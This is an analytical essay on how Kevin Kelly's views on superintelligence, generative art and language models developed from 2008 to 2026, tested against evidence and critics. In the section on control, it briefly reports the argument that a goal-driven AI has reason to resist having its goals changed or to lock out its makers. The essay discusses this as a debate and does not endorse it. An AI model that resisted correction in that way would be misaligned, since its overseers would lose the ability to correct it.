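# Kevin Kelly on generative AI and AI risk since 2022, and whether his view changed

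## What Kelly argued about superintelligence before 2022

Kevin Kelly (born 1952) is an American technology writer and the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, which launched in 1993. Before that, he edited the *Whole Earth Review* and helped found the WELL, an early online community. He gave up the executive editor's post in 1999 but kept a title at the magazine, and he co-founded the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Technologists read him partly for this history and partly for his theory of the technium, his name for all technologies as one interdependent system with its own tendencies. In books such as *What Technology Wants* (2010) and *The Inevitable* (2016), he tries to work out where that system is heading.

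Kelly was never a sceptic about AI as such. In 2009, the online magazine Edge asked scientists and writers *What Will Change Everything?* In his answer, *A New Kind of Mind*, Kelly predicted cheap AI that would be available everywhere, and he expected it to disrupt life hundreds of times more than electricity had. He wrote that it did not have to be superhuman, because its effect would come from being everywhere.

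Kelly rejected a particular story about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The story often starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most mental work about as well as a person. Designing AI is mental work too, so a good enough machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* recounts that Vernor Vinge later used the word "Singularity" for the point at which technical change becomes too fast for anyone to foresee what follows, and that Ray Kurzweil made the term popular. The philosopher David Thorstad counts David Chalmers, Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the idea's defenders.

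### Intelligence and experiments

The word "thinkism" comes from *Thinkism* (2008), a post on Kelly's blog, The Technium. Kelly concedes that he sees nothing in the universe or the human mind that would prevent a machine as smart as a person, and probably nothing that would prevent a smarter one. He thinks a smarter one could well emerge before 2045, the latest date that believers in the Singularity then gave, and he bets on Google to produce it. He then supposes that people recognize a smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and answers that "not much" happens the next day.

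Kelly criticizes a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a group that wanted to prepare for superintelligence. The AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours and solves protein folding a few hours later. It then emails orders to laboratories that make peptides. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly objects that this scenario confuses intelligence with work. He uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that greater intelligence alone can solve problems, without slow experiments in the world.

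His main example is medical. An AI trying to cure cancer or prolong life could read every paper on the human cell almost at once, but it would not find the answer there, because nobody has yet done the experiments that would show how a cell ages or how telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes, fall off. The AI would have to form a hypothesis and test it on living cells. Cells metabolize at their own speed, so the result would take days, months or years, however fast the AI thinks. It would then have to repeat the process over many generations of organisms before anyone reached human patients. Similarly, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulation helps only up to a point, since somebody has to check it against real experiments, which run at the pace of the system being studied.

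This argument works well against the two-day scenario but much less well against a ten-year one. Kelly partly concedes this, since he hopes AI will speed up discovery significantly, but he doesn't estimate by how much, which is the central question. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly's post, addresses this point. It accepts that science needs experiments but argues that an AI could run them faster, more efficiently and in parallel, and could choose better ones. The AI could copy itself thousands of times to staff the work, and might learn from ten experiments what a lesser intelligence would need a thousand to find. It also wouldn't have to understand the cell completely if repairing the damage of ageing turned out to be enough.

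Most of these measures reduce the number of slow experiments that must be run one after another, without making individual cells any faster. Nobody had a good way to estimate that number for cancer or ageing.

Kelly also chose his examples from fields where natural processes limit the speed of research. Mathematicians can work without physical experiments, and programmers can often test an idea in seconds. In 2017 he extended the argument to AI research, saying that new kinds of mind would also take experiments, data and trial and error. They surely would, but those experiments run mostly on computers, so their speed depends on the supply of computing power, which people can increase. Kelly has since reissued *Thinkism* unchanged in his Substack newsletter, which suggests that he still stands by it.

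### Control

*Thinkism* is about speed and hardly touches on danger. Kelly addressed danger in *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, an undated post replying to Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*. Edge published Lanier's piece on 14 November 2014, so Kelly's post cannot be older than that and probably followed soon after. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had recently warned about AI, and Bostrom had just published *Superintelligence*.

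Kelly counts Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, among those who had raised an alarm about AI. Lanier was an odd choice of opponent, because he had called the fear of a world-conquering algorithm a misdirection and had compared belief in a coming superintelligence to superstitious religion. Kelly made much the same comparison three years later.

He makes four claims in the post, starting with the claim that AI is not improving exponentially. The AI researchers he asked could point to exponential growth in inputs such as processors and training data, but not in the resulting intelligence, partly because nobody had a unit for measuring it. From this Kelly concludes that people have decades to correct mistakes. But without a measure of intelligence, nobody can show whether it is growing exponentially, so the researchers' answers don't establish that it isn't.

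Kelly saw AI takeover as an engineering problem. As far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted, and he argued that if one did, they would change the algorithm. He expected the real friction to come from people disagreeing about what an AI should do.

Of the many scenarios he considers, Kelly thinks the least likely is an AI that stops its makers from changing it. He argues that engineers would have little reason to build an AI that nobody can alter, and that a system nobody could hack would be an incredible feat. He also cannot see what an AI would gain by locking people out, and says it might just as well decide to let anyone edit it. People who worried about AI argued that a machine pursuing a goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed, because afterwards it would no longer pursue it. Kelly comes close to this argument when he remarks that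 evolution seems to have made human minds hard to reprogram from within, and that AIs may need "the same self-protection", but he doesn't notice that, if so, an AI would benefit from being hard to alter.

The fourth claim is that AI is an opportunity. To teach machines ethics, people will have to say clearly what they believe, for example about whom a driverless car should hit when it must hit someone. Kelly thinks human ethics are sloppy and would benefit from doing so. He supported making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend, which is now called alignment, and compared it to bringing up children.

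### What "smarter than humans" means

Kelly's best-known attack on superintelligence appeared on 25 April 2017 in Backchannel, Wired's section for long articles, as *The AI Cargo Cult*. Two days later he posted it on his own site under its subtitle, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). Long Now described the essay as "widely-shared" in a notice also titled *The AI Cargo Cult*. Kelly says the question he hears most often at his talks on AI is whether machines will take all the jobs and drive humans extinct. He identifies five assumptions behind that fear and counters them with five "heresies".

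| Assumption that Kelly attacks | Counterclaim that he offers |
|---|---|
| AI is already overtaking people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning |
| People will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like their own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs will not be either |
| Silicon can hold human intelligence | Cost will constrain any copy of human thinking in another medium |
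| Intelligence can expand without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Progress needs other things besides intelligence |

Kelly puts most weight on his claim that intelligence has many dimensions. Bostrom had drawn it as a line running from small animals up to geniuses and beyond. Kelly replies that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla on such a line. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do, but it is dim in other ways. Similarly, a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic and a search engine beats everyone at memory, but he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task.

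In 2008, Kelly was willing to imagine a "no-kidding smarter-than-human AI" and ask what it would change. By 2017 he held that the phrase meant nothing. So he had already become more skeptical of superintelligence before generative AI.

Kelly argued against AGI on the engineering principle that nobody can optimize everything at once. In his view, human intelligence evolved to keep one species alive on one planet and sits in a corner of the space of possible minds. He compared a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, passable at many jobs but worse at each than a specialized tool. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and the writer Erik Hoel, objects that they mistake the constraints on evolved, organic minds for constraints on intelligence in general. Kelly's argument also doesn't rule out a general AI that is worse than specialized AIs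 at every task but better than people at all of them.

Kelly's argument about silicon starts from the principle that all computers are equivalent given unlimited memory and time. Because real computers have neither, he argues, different materials will favour different kinds of thinking, and only something like living brain tissue will think much like a human at a workable speed. He thinks growing such tissue would be so expensive that it would make more sense to have a baby. If he is right, silicon minds will be strange but not necessarily weak, and Kelly himself regards the strangeness as AI's main asset.

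Kelly notes that scientists know of no infinite temperature or speed, and asks why the limit on intelligence should be far above us when it might be at our level. Kurzweil had told him by letter that each new level of AI takes exponentially more effort, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Kelly reads this as almost the opposite of an explosion, though Kurzweil still expected human-level AI by 2029. Kelly expects many new kinds of mind to spread, in "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". Yet his list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create a greater one.

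In the final heresy, Kelly repeats his argument against thinkism. He adds that a simulation can run faster than its subject only if it leaves something out, and that a complete model of a human body would run slower than the body.

Kelly hedges his argument more than his title suggests. He writes that the five assumptions "might be true in the future" and that he could be wrong. He puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero but thinks it highly unlikely. He compares it to an asteroid strike, a risk that justifies supporting people who watch for asteroids but should not govern city planning. He also agrees with OpenAI and others that engineers should build friendly AIs with values that match ours. The asteroid comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because astronomers can count asteroids and Kelly had nothing to count. He based his judgment on the absence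 of evidence in 2017, and he acknowledged that new evidence could overturn it.

### Felten's center fielder

The strongest reply of the time is *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. It has no byline, but Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten almost certainly wrote it, since a commenter addresses the author as "Ed" and Felten wrote the blog's later series on the Singularity. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity* (2018) notes that Felten had been chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission and a deputy chief technology officer at the White House.

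In his later series, Felten calls himself a Singularity skeptic and says he knows of no theoretical reason to expect growth that literally becomes infinite. But he thought it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass ours, quite possibly within our lifetimes. He says superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true, because it needs only to outperform us, not to be human-like or unlimited.

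Felten then disputes the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing, and hitting both accurately and with power, and every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of them. He argues that "better at center field" therefore has a clear meaning even though it covers many skills, and that a machine could be more intelligent than a person in the same sense.

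One commenter replied that people know which skills make up center field and can measure them, which is hardly true of intelligence. That is fair, but something can be hard to measure and still be meaningful. This leaves Kelly with a prediction that trade-offs will keep any single system from beating people at everything. Felten expected machines to pass people gradually, in more and more dimensions. If he was right, superintelligence need not arrive on a particular day, and machines could pull ahead in the skills that matter most while people still led in others.

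### Claims to check against later statements

Kelly could be wrong about what AI can do and still be right about its danger, or the reverse. For example, a machine might prove far more capable than he expected, but people could still correct it.

On capability:

1. The resources going into AI grow exponentially, but its intelligence does not (2014, 2017).
2. No AI will be general-purpose, and no single one will do everything better than people (2017).
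3. AIs on silicon will think differently from people, and this difference is their chief value (2017).
4. Intelligence has limits, which may lie close to the human level (2017).
5. A smarter-than-human AI will not bring instant discoveries, because experiments take time (2008, 2017).

On danger:

6. People will be able to correct an AI that behaves badly, and will have decades to do so (2014).
7. An AI that reprograms itself to lock people out is the least likely of many scenarios (2014).
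8. Teaching ethics to AIs is an opportunity for people to improve their own (2014).
9. Superhuman AI is a remote existential threat, worth some work but no guide for policy (2017).

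## Image generators and the future of artists

The image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 all became widely available in 2022. They make new pictures from a user's typed description. Kelly spent six months playing with these tools and wrote about them for *Wired* in *Picture Limitless Creativity at Your Fingertips*. The article appeared online in November 2022 and in print, as *Engines of Wow*, in February 2023.

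Kelly opens the article with Lee Unkrich, who directed *Toy Story 3* at Pixar. As a schoolboy, Unkrich marvelled at a picture of a train on a computer screen, until he learned that people had laboriously programmed it. Decades later, he got pictures from DALL-E just by typing requests. According to NAB Amplify, a trade site for broadcasters that summarized the article, Unkrich told Kelly that it felt like "a miracle" and that the results brought tears to his eyes. Kelly reported that people were already making more than 20 million images a day on four services.

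### Long conversations with a generator

Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, work by removing noise. In training, engineers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the system learns to predict what they added. It can then start from pure noise and subtract a little at a time until it has a picture that fits the user's request, or "prompt". A number called the seed determines the starting noise. Kelly points out that nobody could realistically reproduce an image without its seed, even with the same prompt.

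Anyone can get a picture this way, but Kelly argues that a good one takes "very long conversations" between person and machine. He says a distinctive image often comes after about 50 earlier steps. The user picks one version out of many, regenerates parts of it, extends it beyond its edges and perhaps finishes it in Photoshop. Kelly compares this process to photography, which also seemed at first to require only pushing a button, and to film directing, because directors prompt actors. He calls the generators "alien collaborators", in line with his 2017 claim that machine minds will be unlike ours.

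The illustrator Christoph Niemann, quoted in Willison (2025), describes his work as a search full of dead ends, in which unexpected turns produce the ideas. He says he can't make art when he is shut out of those moments. This is a good objection to typing one prompt and accepting the result. It is a weaker objection to the 50-step process, which also has dead ends, although the user still chooses among turns that the generator produced.

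Kelly makes art with AI himself. In Conversations with Tyler's *Kevin Kelly on Advice, Travel, and Tech* (2023), he said that he made one piece of art a day and posted it online. He had made the pieces by himself the year before and was now making them with AI. A generator can in theory make any image, but its user has to get to that image through language, and Kelly had pictures in mind that he thought he would never reach with words.

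He also uses chatbots for writing, mostly to get started. In an interview that Lenovo republished as *How Kevin Kelly is using AI in his creative process*, he called their work "intern level" and said they need pushing to do better than the average of their training data. By spring 2025, according to Every's *Transcript* of a podcast, he valued them for helping him start a draft and organize his material.

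### "Not a single human artist"

Several of the article's forecasts are too open-ended to disprove soon. Kelly expected AI to make films and games as quick to produce as novels or songs, and millions of amateurs to invent new genres with it. His forecast that "not a single human artist will lose their job" because of the new technology is much easier to disprove.

His reason is that most AI images fill places that had no image before. Someone who can't draw or afford an illustrator might use a generator to add pictures to a text-only newsletter. Kelly expected the same in emails, text messages, blogs and books. He argues that photography likewise greatly increased the number of places where pictures appeared, and did not end illustration.

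This explains why the number of images can grow much faster than the number of lost commissions, but it does not show that no commissions are lost. Kelly writes only that AI images "usually" do not replace an artist's work, and at 20 million images a day, one replacement in a thousand would come to 20,000 a day. The history of photography is also less comforting than he suggests, because although illustration survived, photographers took most of the trade in painted miniature portraits.

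Kelly later described AI images as even more private. In *An Audience of One*, an undated post on his blog, he estimates that people generate roughly 50 million images a day and says that hardly anyone but their makers sees them. He says people make them for pleasure, much as they keep a sketchbook, and that he typically spends 30 to 60 minutes on one. He told Every that he had used a chatbot to build an alternative history, which starts with Leonardo da Vinci, Martin Luther and Christopher Columbus stuck in the same hotel on a snowy night. He began ten novels from it and intended to show them to nobody.

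In the same interview, he guessed that 99.999% of AI images have an audience of one. Taken literally, that would leave only 500 images a day with a larger audience, which is far too few. But he is right that a picture someone makes for fun takes no work from an illustrator. The threat to illustrators comes from the small share of images that publishers, advertisers and game studios use, and that share is hard to estimate from the total number of images.

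The evidence on artists' work has to cover lost jobs among employed artists, and lost commissions and lower fees among freelancers.

The news site Rest of World reported in April 2023 that a game-art studio in Chongqing, China, had laid off five of its fifteen character illustrators that year. An illustrator at the studio partly blamed image generators. This is only one person's explanation, and the Chinese games industry had other troubles at the time. But Kelly's forecast about jobs allows no exceptions, so one well-supported case would refute it.

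The best evidence on commissions comes from *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), in which Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied more than a million job posts on a large online freelancing platform from July 2021 to July 2023. After the image generators came out, posts for image creation fell by 17% relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. The study counts job posts, so it doesn't measure how many artists left the trade or what the rest earned. It also covers only one platform, where many of the jobs are small.

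Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on the platform Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). They found that freelancers in the occupations most exposed to image generators got less work and earned less after the tools appeared. They found a similar drop among writers after ChatGPT was released. A strong record of past work did not protect people from the drop, which is some evidence against the hope that AI will take only the mediocre work.

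In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union whose members include illustrators, surveyed nearly 800 members of all professions about commissions and fees. Of the illustrators, 26% said they had already lost work to generative AI, and 37% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, so the percentages probably do not represent illustrators in general.

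Together, these findings mean that Kelly's forecast cannot be defended as he worded it. They also suggest that "job" was the wrong word, since much of the harm fell on freelancers, who got fewer commissions and lower pay. They do not show that the profession collapsed. All of them date from the early years of image generators, which have improved a great deal since, so they cannot show how large the loss is in 2026.

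Kelly soon spoke more cautiously. In a 2023 interview, Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, he said he was not aware of anyone who had lost a job to AI "so far". He thought a few occupations, such as transcribing talks, might disappear, while the tasks in most jobs would change. He gave the photographer Chase Jarvis much the same answer that spring. According to Jarvis's summary in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Kelly thinks the tools are more likely to change creative jobs than to eliminate them. This view is more reasonable than the one in *Wired*, but much harder to test.

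In *The New Creativity* (2023), a teacher welcomes Kelly's article and agrees that image generators let more people express themselves visually. But the teacher notes that Kelly never explains what place remains for human art once machines do the routine work, or how people will learn a difficult craft when a machine can do the exercises for them. Illustrators have traditionally learned by doing small, routine commissions, which are the easiest for a client to give to a generator.

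### Training data

Generators learn from enormous numbers of pictures and texts, which their makers mostly collected without asking the artists and writers. Many artists object that companies used their work without consent or payment to build a product that competes with them.

Early on, Kelly predicted that resistance to copying would fail. He told Noahpinion that the technium tends to copy whatever can be copied, listed "art for AI training" among the things people try in vain to protect, and called impeding copying "a losing game". His prediction leaves open whether artists deserve payment.

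Kelly went further in *Paying AIs to Read My Books*, which he wrote after the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had taken from a pirate library. He predicts that authors will soon pay AI companies to train on their books, because writers whose work AIs haven't been trained on will be practically unknown. Corbet, a programmer and journalist, replied that the post made him want to find a different world to live in. Kelly's prediction makes some sense for an author who wants influence, but less for an illustrator, who gains little when an image generator has learned to do the same work for her clients.

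Kelly first made a case for AI fair use on the merits in September 2026, in *Arguments in Favor of AI Fair Use*. Fair use is the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. They tend to favor a "transformative" use, one that gives the material a new purpose or character. Kelly presents his thirteen points as notes for thinking aloud and says he has left out the many arguments against.

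Most of Kelly's points rest on what happens in training. He says that a model turns expression, which copyright protects, into an abstraction called latent space, which contains no expression or copies and cannot be turned back into the original works. He argues that the model's output has new uses, such as repairing a device or planning a marketing campaign, that do not replace reading a book. He adds that any single work contributes almost nothing, because nearly all of its content is redundant, and that nobody could calculate its influence. He compares a model to a student, whose learning we do not judge by whether she bought or borrowed her books.

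Kelly's claim that training can't be reversed is too strong. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues got Stable Diffusion to reproduce about a hundred of its training images almost exactly, mostly pictures that had appeared many times in the data. Those were a tiny fraction of the training images, so Kelly is right about the typical image, but a model can store a near copy of some images. Two months before the fair use essay, Kelly himself had compared a language model to "a small zip file", which can be unpacked to recover the original.

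Artists have a better reply on the question of market harm, because Kelly's examples of new uses all come from text. An image generator that produces a book cover does the same job as a cover illustrator, for the same customers. The argument that each artist contributes very little also has a gap. One artist's pictures may add almost nothing to a model, but the model couldn't be built without artists' pictures as a whole, and a collective licence could pay for them without measuring each artist's influence.

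Finally, Kelly argues for publicly funded models, trained on all texts and open to everyone at cost. He fears that a ban on free training would make them impossible. Such models would answer the complaint that a few companies profit from everyone's work, but illustrators would face the same competition from a public generator.

US courts have not settled whether training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* calls this the most important copyright question facing them. Lee (2025), a law professor, told a Senate subcommittee about two June 2025 rulings in lawsuits by book authors. Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its keeping of pirated books was not. Kelly's comparison with borrowed library books leaves out that distinction. Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had not proved harm to their market, but he warned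 that such harm could decide other cases. Neither ruling binds other courts. Visual artists have been litigating the question since January 2023, when several of them sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt.

### Latent space as a medium

Kelly had explained latent space at more length in July 2026, in *Latent Space as a New Medium*. He asks the reader to imagine a map with billions of dimensions, in which every concept is a direction. A user can push a shoe or a chimney towards cats or fluffiness, or move a black-and-white sketch towards a watercolour by the American painter Winslow Homer. Users can move ideas in the same way, for example by asking how history would have gone if the Romans had discovered gunpowder.

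The picture is broadly right, but Kelly confuses the map's directions with the model's parameters. The parameters are the adjustable values the model uses to compute its position on the map, which has far fewer dimensions. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters but represented each piece of text with 12,288 numbers.

Kelly then suggests several uses for such a map. People could look for gaps between known things, such as bluegrass and ballet, and ask whether a gap is empty because nothing can exist there or because nobody has looked. They could measure how similar two folk melodies are, or apply a solution from one science to another. He expects people to revisit obsolete models for their glitches, as they now enjoy the grain of old film. He thinks an artist will eventually be able to train a private model on chosen books, diaries and earlier work, so that everything made with it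 carries a personal slant. He puts the present cost of training a new model at half a billion dollars.

Kelly calls these ideas speculations, and the one about gaps is the most doubtful. A model can always produce something between bluegrass and ballet, but the result may not be worth having, and someone still has to judge it. He also expects simulations in latent space to "quickly substitute for initial experiments", which is in some tension with his earlier *Thinkism*, where he stressed how much science depends on slow experiments in the world. The two views can both hold if simulations replace only the initial experiments.

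Kelly has changed some of his views on AI and creativity since 2022, but he still holds his main view, that the best work comes from a person and a machine together and that the machines will lead to more art. In 2023 he thought of the generator as an intern and of language as a barrier between him and the pictures he wanted. By 2026 he was writing of "superhuman answers" and of patterns inside the models for which people have no words, and he wanted artists to explore them. He has also retreated from saying that "not a single" artist would lose work to the milder claim that jobs will change. In his latent space essay he proposes new occupations, such as prospecting for those patterns, but he does not mention the illustrators whose commissions he had said were safe.

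## How language models affected his account of intelligence

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five years after Kelly argued that no AI would be general-purpose. A large language model (LLM) learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and a single one can write a sonnet, repair a program or explain a contract. Kelly first responded by playing down how much thinking these tasks required.

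In his 2023 interview with Noahpinion, Kelly called AI underhyped but said that machine learning was, for the moment, overhyped and "not as smart as it seems". He supposed that the human mind has perhaps a dozen modes of thinking. He said engineers had reproduced two of them, perception and pattern matching, but had made no real progress on symbolic logic or deduction. In his view, chess, Go, painting and even writing a paragraph had turned out to be "more mechanical than we thought". This last argument could be used to dismiss any achievement by a machine, because someone who calls each skill mechanical as soon as a machine learns it will never conclude that a machine thinks.

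That April, six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Tyler Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler what he had last changed his mind about. Kelly named the American Civil War, which he had come to think the Union should not have fought. He also said he had thought brain-computer interfaces were a century away and now expected them perhaps within 25 years. He said "the real shock" of the new AI systems was that people could operate them by conversation, which was a point about their interface rather than their intelligence.

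### Three modes of thinking

In his March 2026 essay *Three Modes of Cognition*, Kelly divides intelligence into knowledge reasoning, world sense and continuous learning. He says LLMs have only the first, and he explains why in essays from the following months.

Kelly discusses knowledge reasoning in *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, posted on The Technium by the end of June. He argues that a grammar book is nearly enough to produce one coherent sentence, but a paragraph that keeps to its topic takes logic, and an essay takes clear thinking. A scientific paper sets out a hypothesis and evidence, and an online debate contains something like a lawyer's deductions. The order of the words in such texts reflects their writers' reasoning, so a system that learns to continue them also learns some patterns of reasoning. Kelly concludes that LLMs' intelligence comes from human writing, since nobody programmed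 it in.

Kelly now lists deduction and analogy among language models' strengths, along with recall and grammar. Three years earlier he had seen no real progress on deduction, so he has clearly changed his mind about that, although he doesn't mention his earlier view.

His explanation fits the first chatbots better than the current models. AI companies now also train LLMs on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, and reward the attempts that succeed. A model trained this way learns from its own attempts as well as from human writing. Kelly leaves out this training, which probably accounts for much of the improvement in reasoning since his 2023 interviews.

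World sense is the knowledge a body needs to move around: an intuition about gravity, very fast vision and an awareness of three dimensions. In The Technium's *Worldbuilding with Spatial Intelligence* (August 2026), Kelly says that today's AIs "flail, flounder, and stall" when engineers put them in robots. He blames a lack of data. The internet held an enormous store of text, but nobody has a comparable record of how water splashes, clay squishes or fabric falls. He expects companies to get one from YouTube, security cameras, smart glasses and the robots themselves, and thinks some may sell robots below cost to collect the data. At the end of October, he wrote in a list of links on The Technium that Google's Genie 4, which generates 3D scenes that people can move through, was "a genuine world model". So he may already be granting AI part of world sense, though a system that can generate 3D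 scenes can't necessarily do physical tasks.

A mind that learns continuously keeps changing as it works. An LLM can use what a person tells it during a task, but its parameters stay the same because companies usually fix them when training ends. Kelly guesses that human insight comes from going over a problem repeatedly and compounding small differences until they produce a breakthrough. He doubts that bigger models will achieve this, and suspects that scaling will bring diminishing returns. He is betting that the next leap will come from something as unexpected as the first.

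Part of his reason is that the brain runs on about 25 watts, which he takes as a sign that intelligence doesn't need gigantic data centers. He is probably right that engineers can make AI far more efficient. But if they do, a data center could do far more than it can today, which makes it harder to believe that intelligence stops somewhere near human level.

### Did LLMs surprise him?

Kelly expresses his own surprise only through words like "us" and "anyone", which must include him. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, he mostly describes the surprise of researchers, who were "stunned" and "shocked", but he also writes that neural networks, the kind of system behind LLMs, "keep surprising us" and have taken us further than we expected. In *Still Out of Control*, a 2021 Technium piece that he updated in May 2026, he looks back at his 1994 book *Out of Control* and says neural networks have worked "much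 better than anyone predicted".

Kelly doesn't connect this surprise with his 2017 essay. In *Still Out of Control* he treats neural networks as a perfect example of the decentralized, bottom-up systems his book described, and he finds nothing in the book to retract except typos. He can fairly claim that success, since the book briefly discussed neural networks, but the success doesn't support his later forecast that AIs would not be general-purpose.

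A note that Kelly posted on 31 July 2026 is weak evidence that he considers AGI by 2028 plausible, but not that he predicts it. As reproduced in RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, an automated feed of his blog, the note recommends a profile of the roboticist Hans Moravec and "his correct prediction 40 years of AGI in 2028". Taken literally, this means that AGI will arrive in 2028. But nobody could know in 2026 that a forecast for 2028 was correct, and the words "Was Right About AI" are in the profile's title, so Kelly may just have been repeating it. He also wrote in the note that Moravec was "both right and wrong". In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, he says that the big AI companies are betting that they can reach AGI by scaling up LLMs, and that we don't know if this is the way.

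### A swarm of AIs

Kelly has been much more consistent in expecting a great many AIs, most of them out of sight. He told Noahpinion that nobody would ever encounter 90% of AIs, because they would run in back offices, like plumbing in a wall. In September 2026, he reportedly told an audience in China that within five years, 99% of AIs would not deal with humans at all.

In *Swarm Intelligence* (October 2026), he describes a world 50 years ahead that he thinks is more likely than "one huge AI in the sky". Countless small AIs surround people like air. Some are about as smart as an insect and others are mathematical geniuses, but most do dull, specialized jobs. They hand work to each other, check it and build reputations through shared protocols. People have one or two personal agents and otherwise hardly notice AI, except when it fails.

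LLMs had little influence on this forecast. In *Embrace the Swarm*, a chapter of his 1998 book *New Rules for the New Economy*, Kelly wrote that technology becomes invisible as it becomes ubiquitous. His example was the electric motor. In 1918, the Sears catalog sold a single "Home Motor" to run all of a family's appliances, but later appliances had their own motors. *The business plans of the next 10,000 startups are easy to forecast* (2014) quotes his prediction that AI would be a cheap utility, "almost invisible except when it blinks off".

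Kelly has added an argument about cost. In *Most Improbable Agent of You* (October 2026), he estimates that the cost of a given level of AI capability halves every six to seven months, and infers that an individual will be able to train a model like today's best within about a decade. The arithmetic works if the trend lasts, since ten years of halving would reduce the cost of a training run from half a billion dollars to roughly $500 to $3,500. Kelly concedes that the individual's AI would then be ten years out of date, but he thinks it would be good enough for 99% of what most jobs need.

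The weak point in Kelly's argument is that many AIs need not mean many minds. A company can run millions of copies of one model, give each a different job and keep them all in back offices. Kelly's forecast that AIs will be invisible would then come true without the "thousands of species" he expects. He admits that AI is now probably as centralized as it will ever be, because the most reliable way to improve it is to make it bigger, and few organizations can afford that.

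Kelly's swarm could also be a superintelligence. He writes that it will be more powerful than its parts, which will include the best models of the time, and that much of its behavior will feel alien. If the swarm far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task, it fits the usual definition of superintelligence. In that case, Kelly and the people who expect superintelligence disagree about whether it will be one machine or many.

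### A bet on basketball

Kelly rarely puts a date on his claim that nobody can optimize everything at once, but he did in a bet with the writer Craig Mod. Mod says robots will beat the best human basketball players in a regulation game by 2040. In *Robot Basketball* (September 2026), Kelly says they won't. The robots must be no bigger than professional players and must follow the standard rules on substitutions and length of play. The winner buys a round of gelato.

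Kelly's main reason is that designers can build a machine that shoots, sprints, jumps or dribbles very well, but will struggle to combine these abilities without trade-offs. He adds that robots are stiff, break when they fall and can't play through an injury. He also estimates that a human uses about 400 watts during a game and a robot working hard uses 2,000.

The energy argument is the weakest. A professional game has 48 minutes of play, so a robot drawing 2,000 watts throughout would use 1.6 kilowatt-hours, which a battery of roughly ten kilograms can hold. It could also swap batteries on the bench. Contact is a more serious problem. Roberts and Portus, who work on robotics and sport at Queensland University of Technology, report that a robot has beaten an elite table tennis player by reacting faster and more consistently, but table tennis doesn't involve physical contact between players.

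Kelly thinks robots might beat an average basketball player or a decent high school team by 2040, but he expects any robot that wins at basketball to be useless at volleyball. This makes the bet a good test of his views on bodies, but it provides little evidence about minds, since one LLM can already do many unrelated kinds of mental work.

### The 2017 claims in 2026

| Claim in 2017 | Status by 2026 | Later text |
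|---|---|---|
| "Smarter than humans" has no meaning | Softened | Machines are "smarter than we are in some ways" (*Conscious or Not*) |
| AI's inputs grow exponentially, but its intelligence does not | Softened | He only suspects diminishing returns from scale (*Why Are LLMs Smart?*) |
| No AI will be general-purpose | Reversed for knowledge work | The leading models are "generalists" (*Most Improbable Agent of You*) |
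| No single AI will do everything better than people | Repeated in a different form | No AI will be as smart as all AIs together (*New Units of Knowledge*) |
| AIs on silicon will think differently from people, which is their chief value | First half repeated, second half softened | Much of the swarm's intelligence will feel alien (*Swarm Intelligence*) |
| Intelligence has limits, perhaps near the human level | Limits repeated, human level dropped | AI "will have limits and costs" (*New Units of Knowledge*) |
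| A smarter AI will not bring instant discoveries | Softened | AI will speed up most scientific and technical fields (*Robot Basketball*) |

The first row matters most because Kelly's 2017 argument relied mainly on the claim that intelligence has many dimensions. In The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence* (August 2026), he writes that we don't know whether intelligence has "one dimension or many", or how to measure it. This position is easier to defend, but it removes his basis for calling the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

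He has also reversed himself on general-purpose AI without saying so. By August 2026 he was crediting LLMs with "a PhD level of knowledge in literally every subject". He still prefers specialized and personal AIs and complains that the leading models give average answers. But his 2017 prediction was about which AIs engineers could build, not which ones are worth having.

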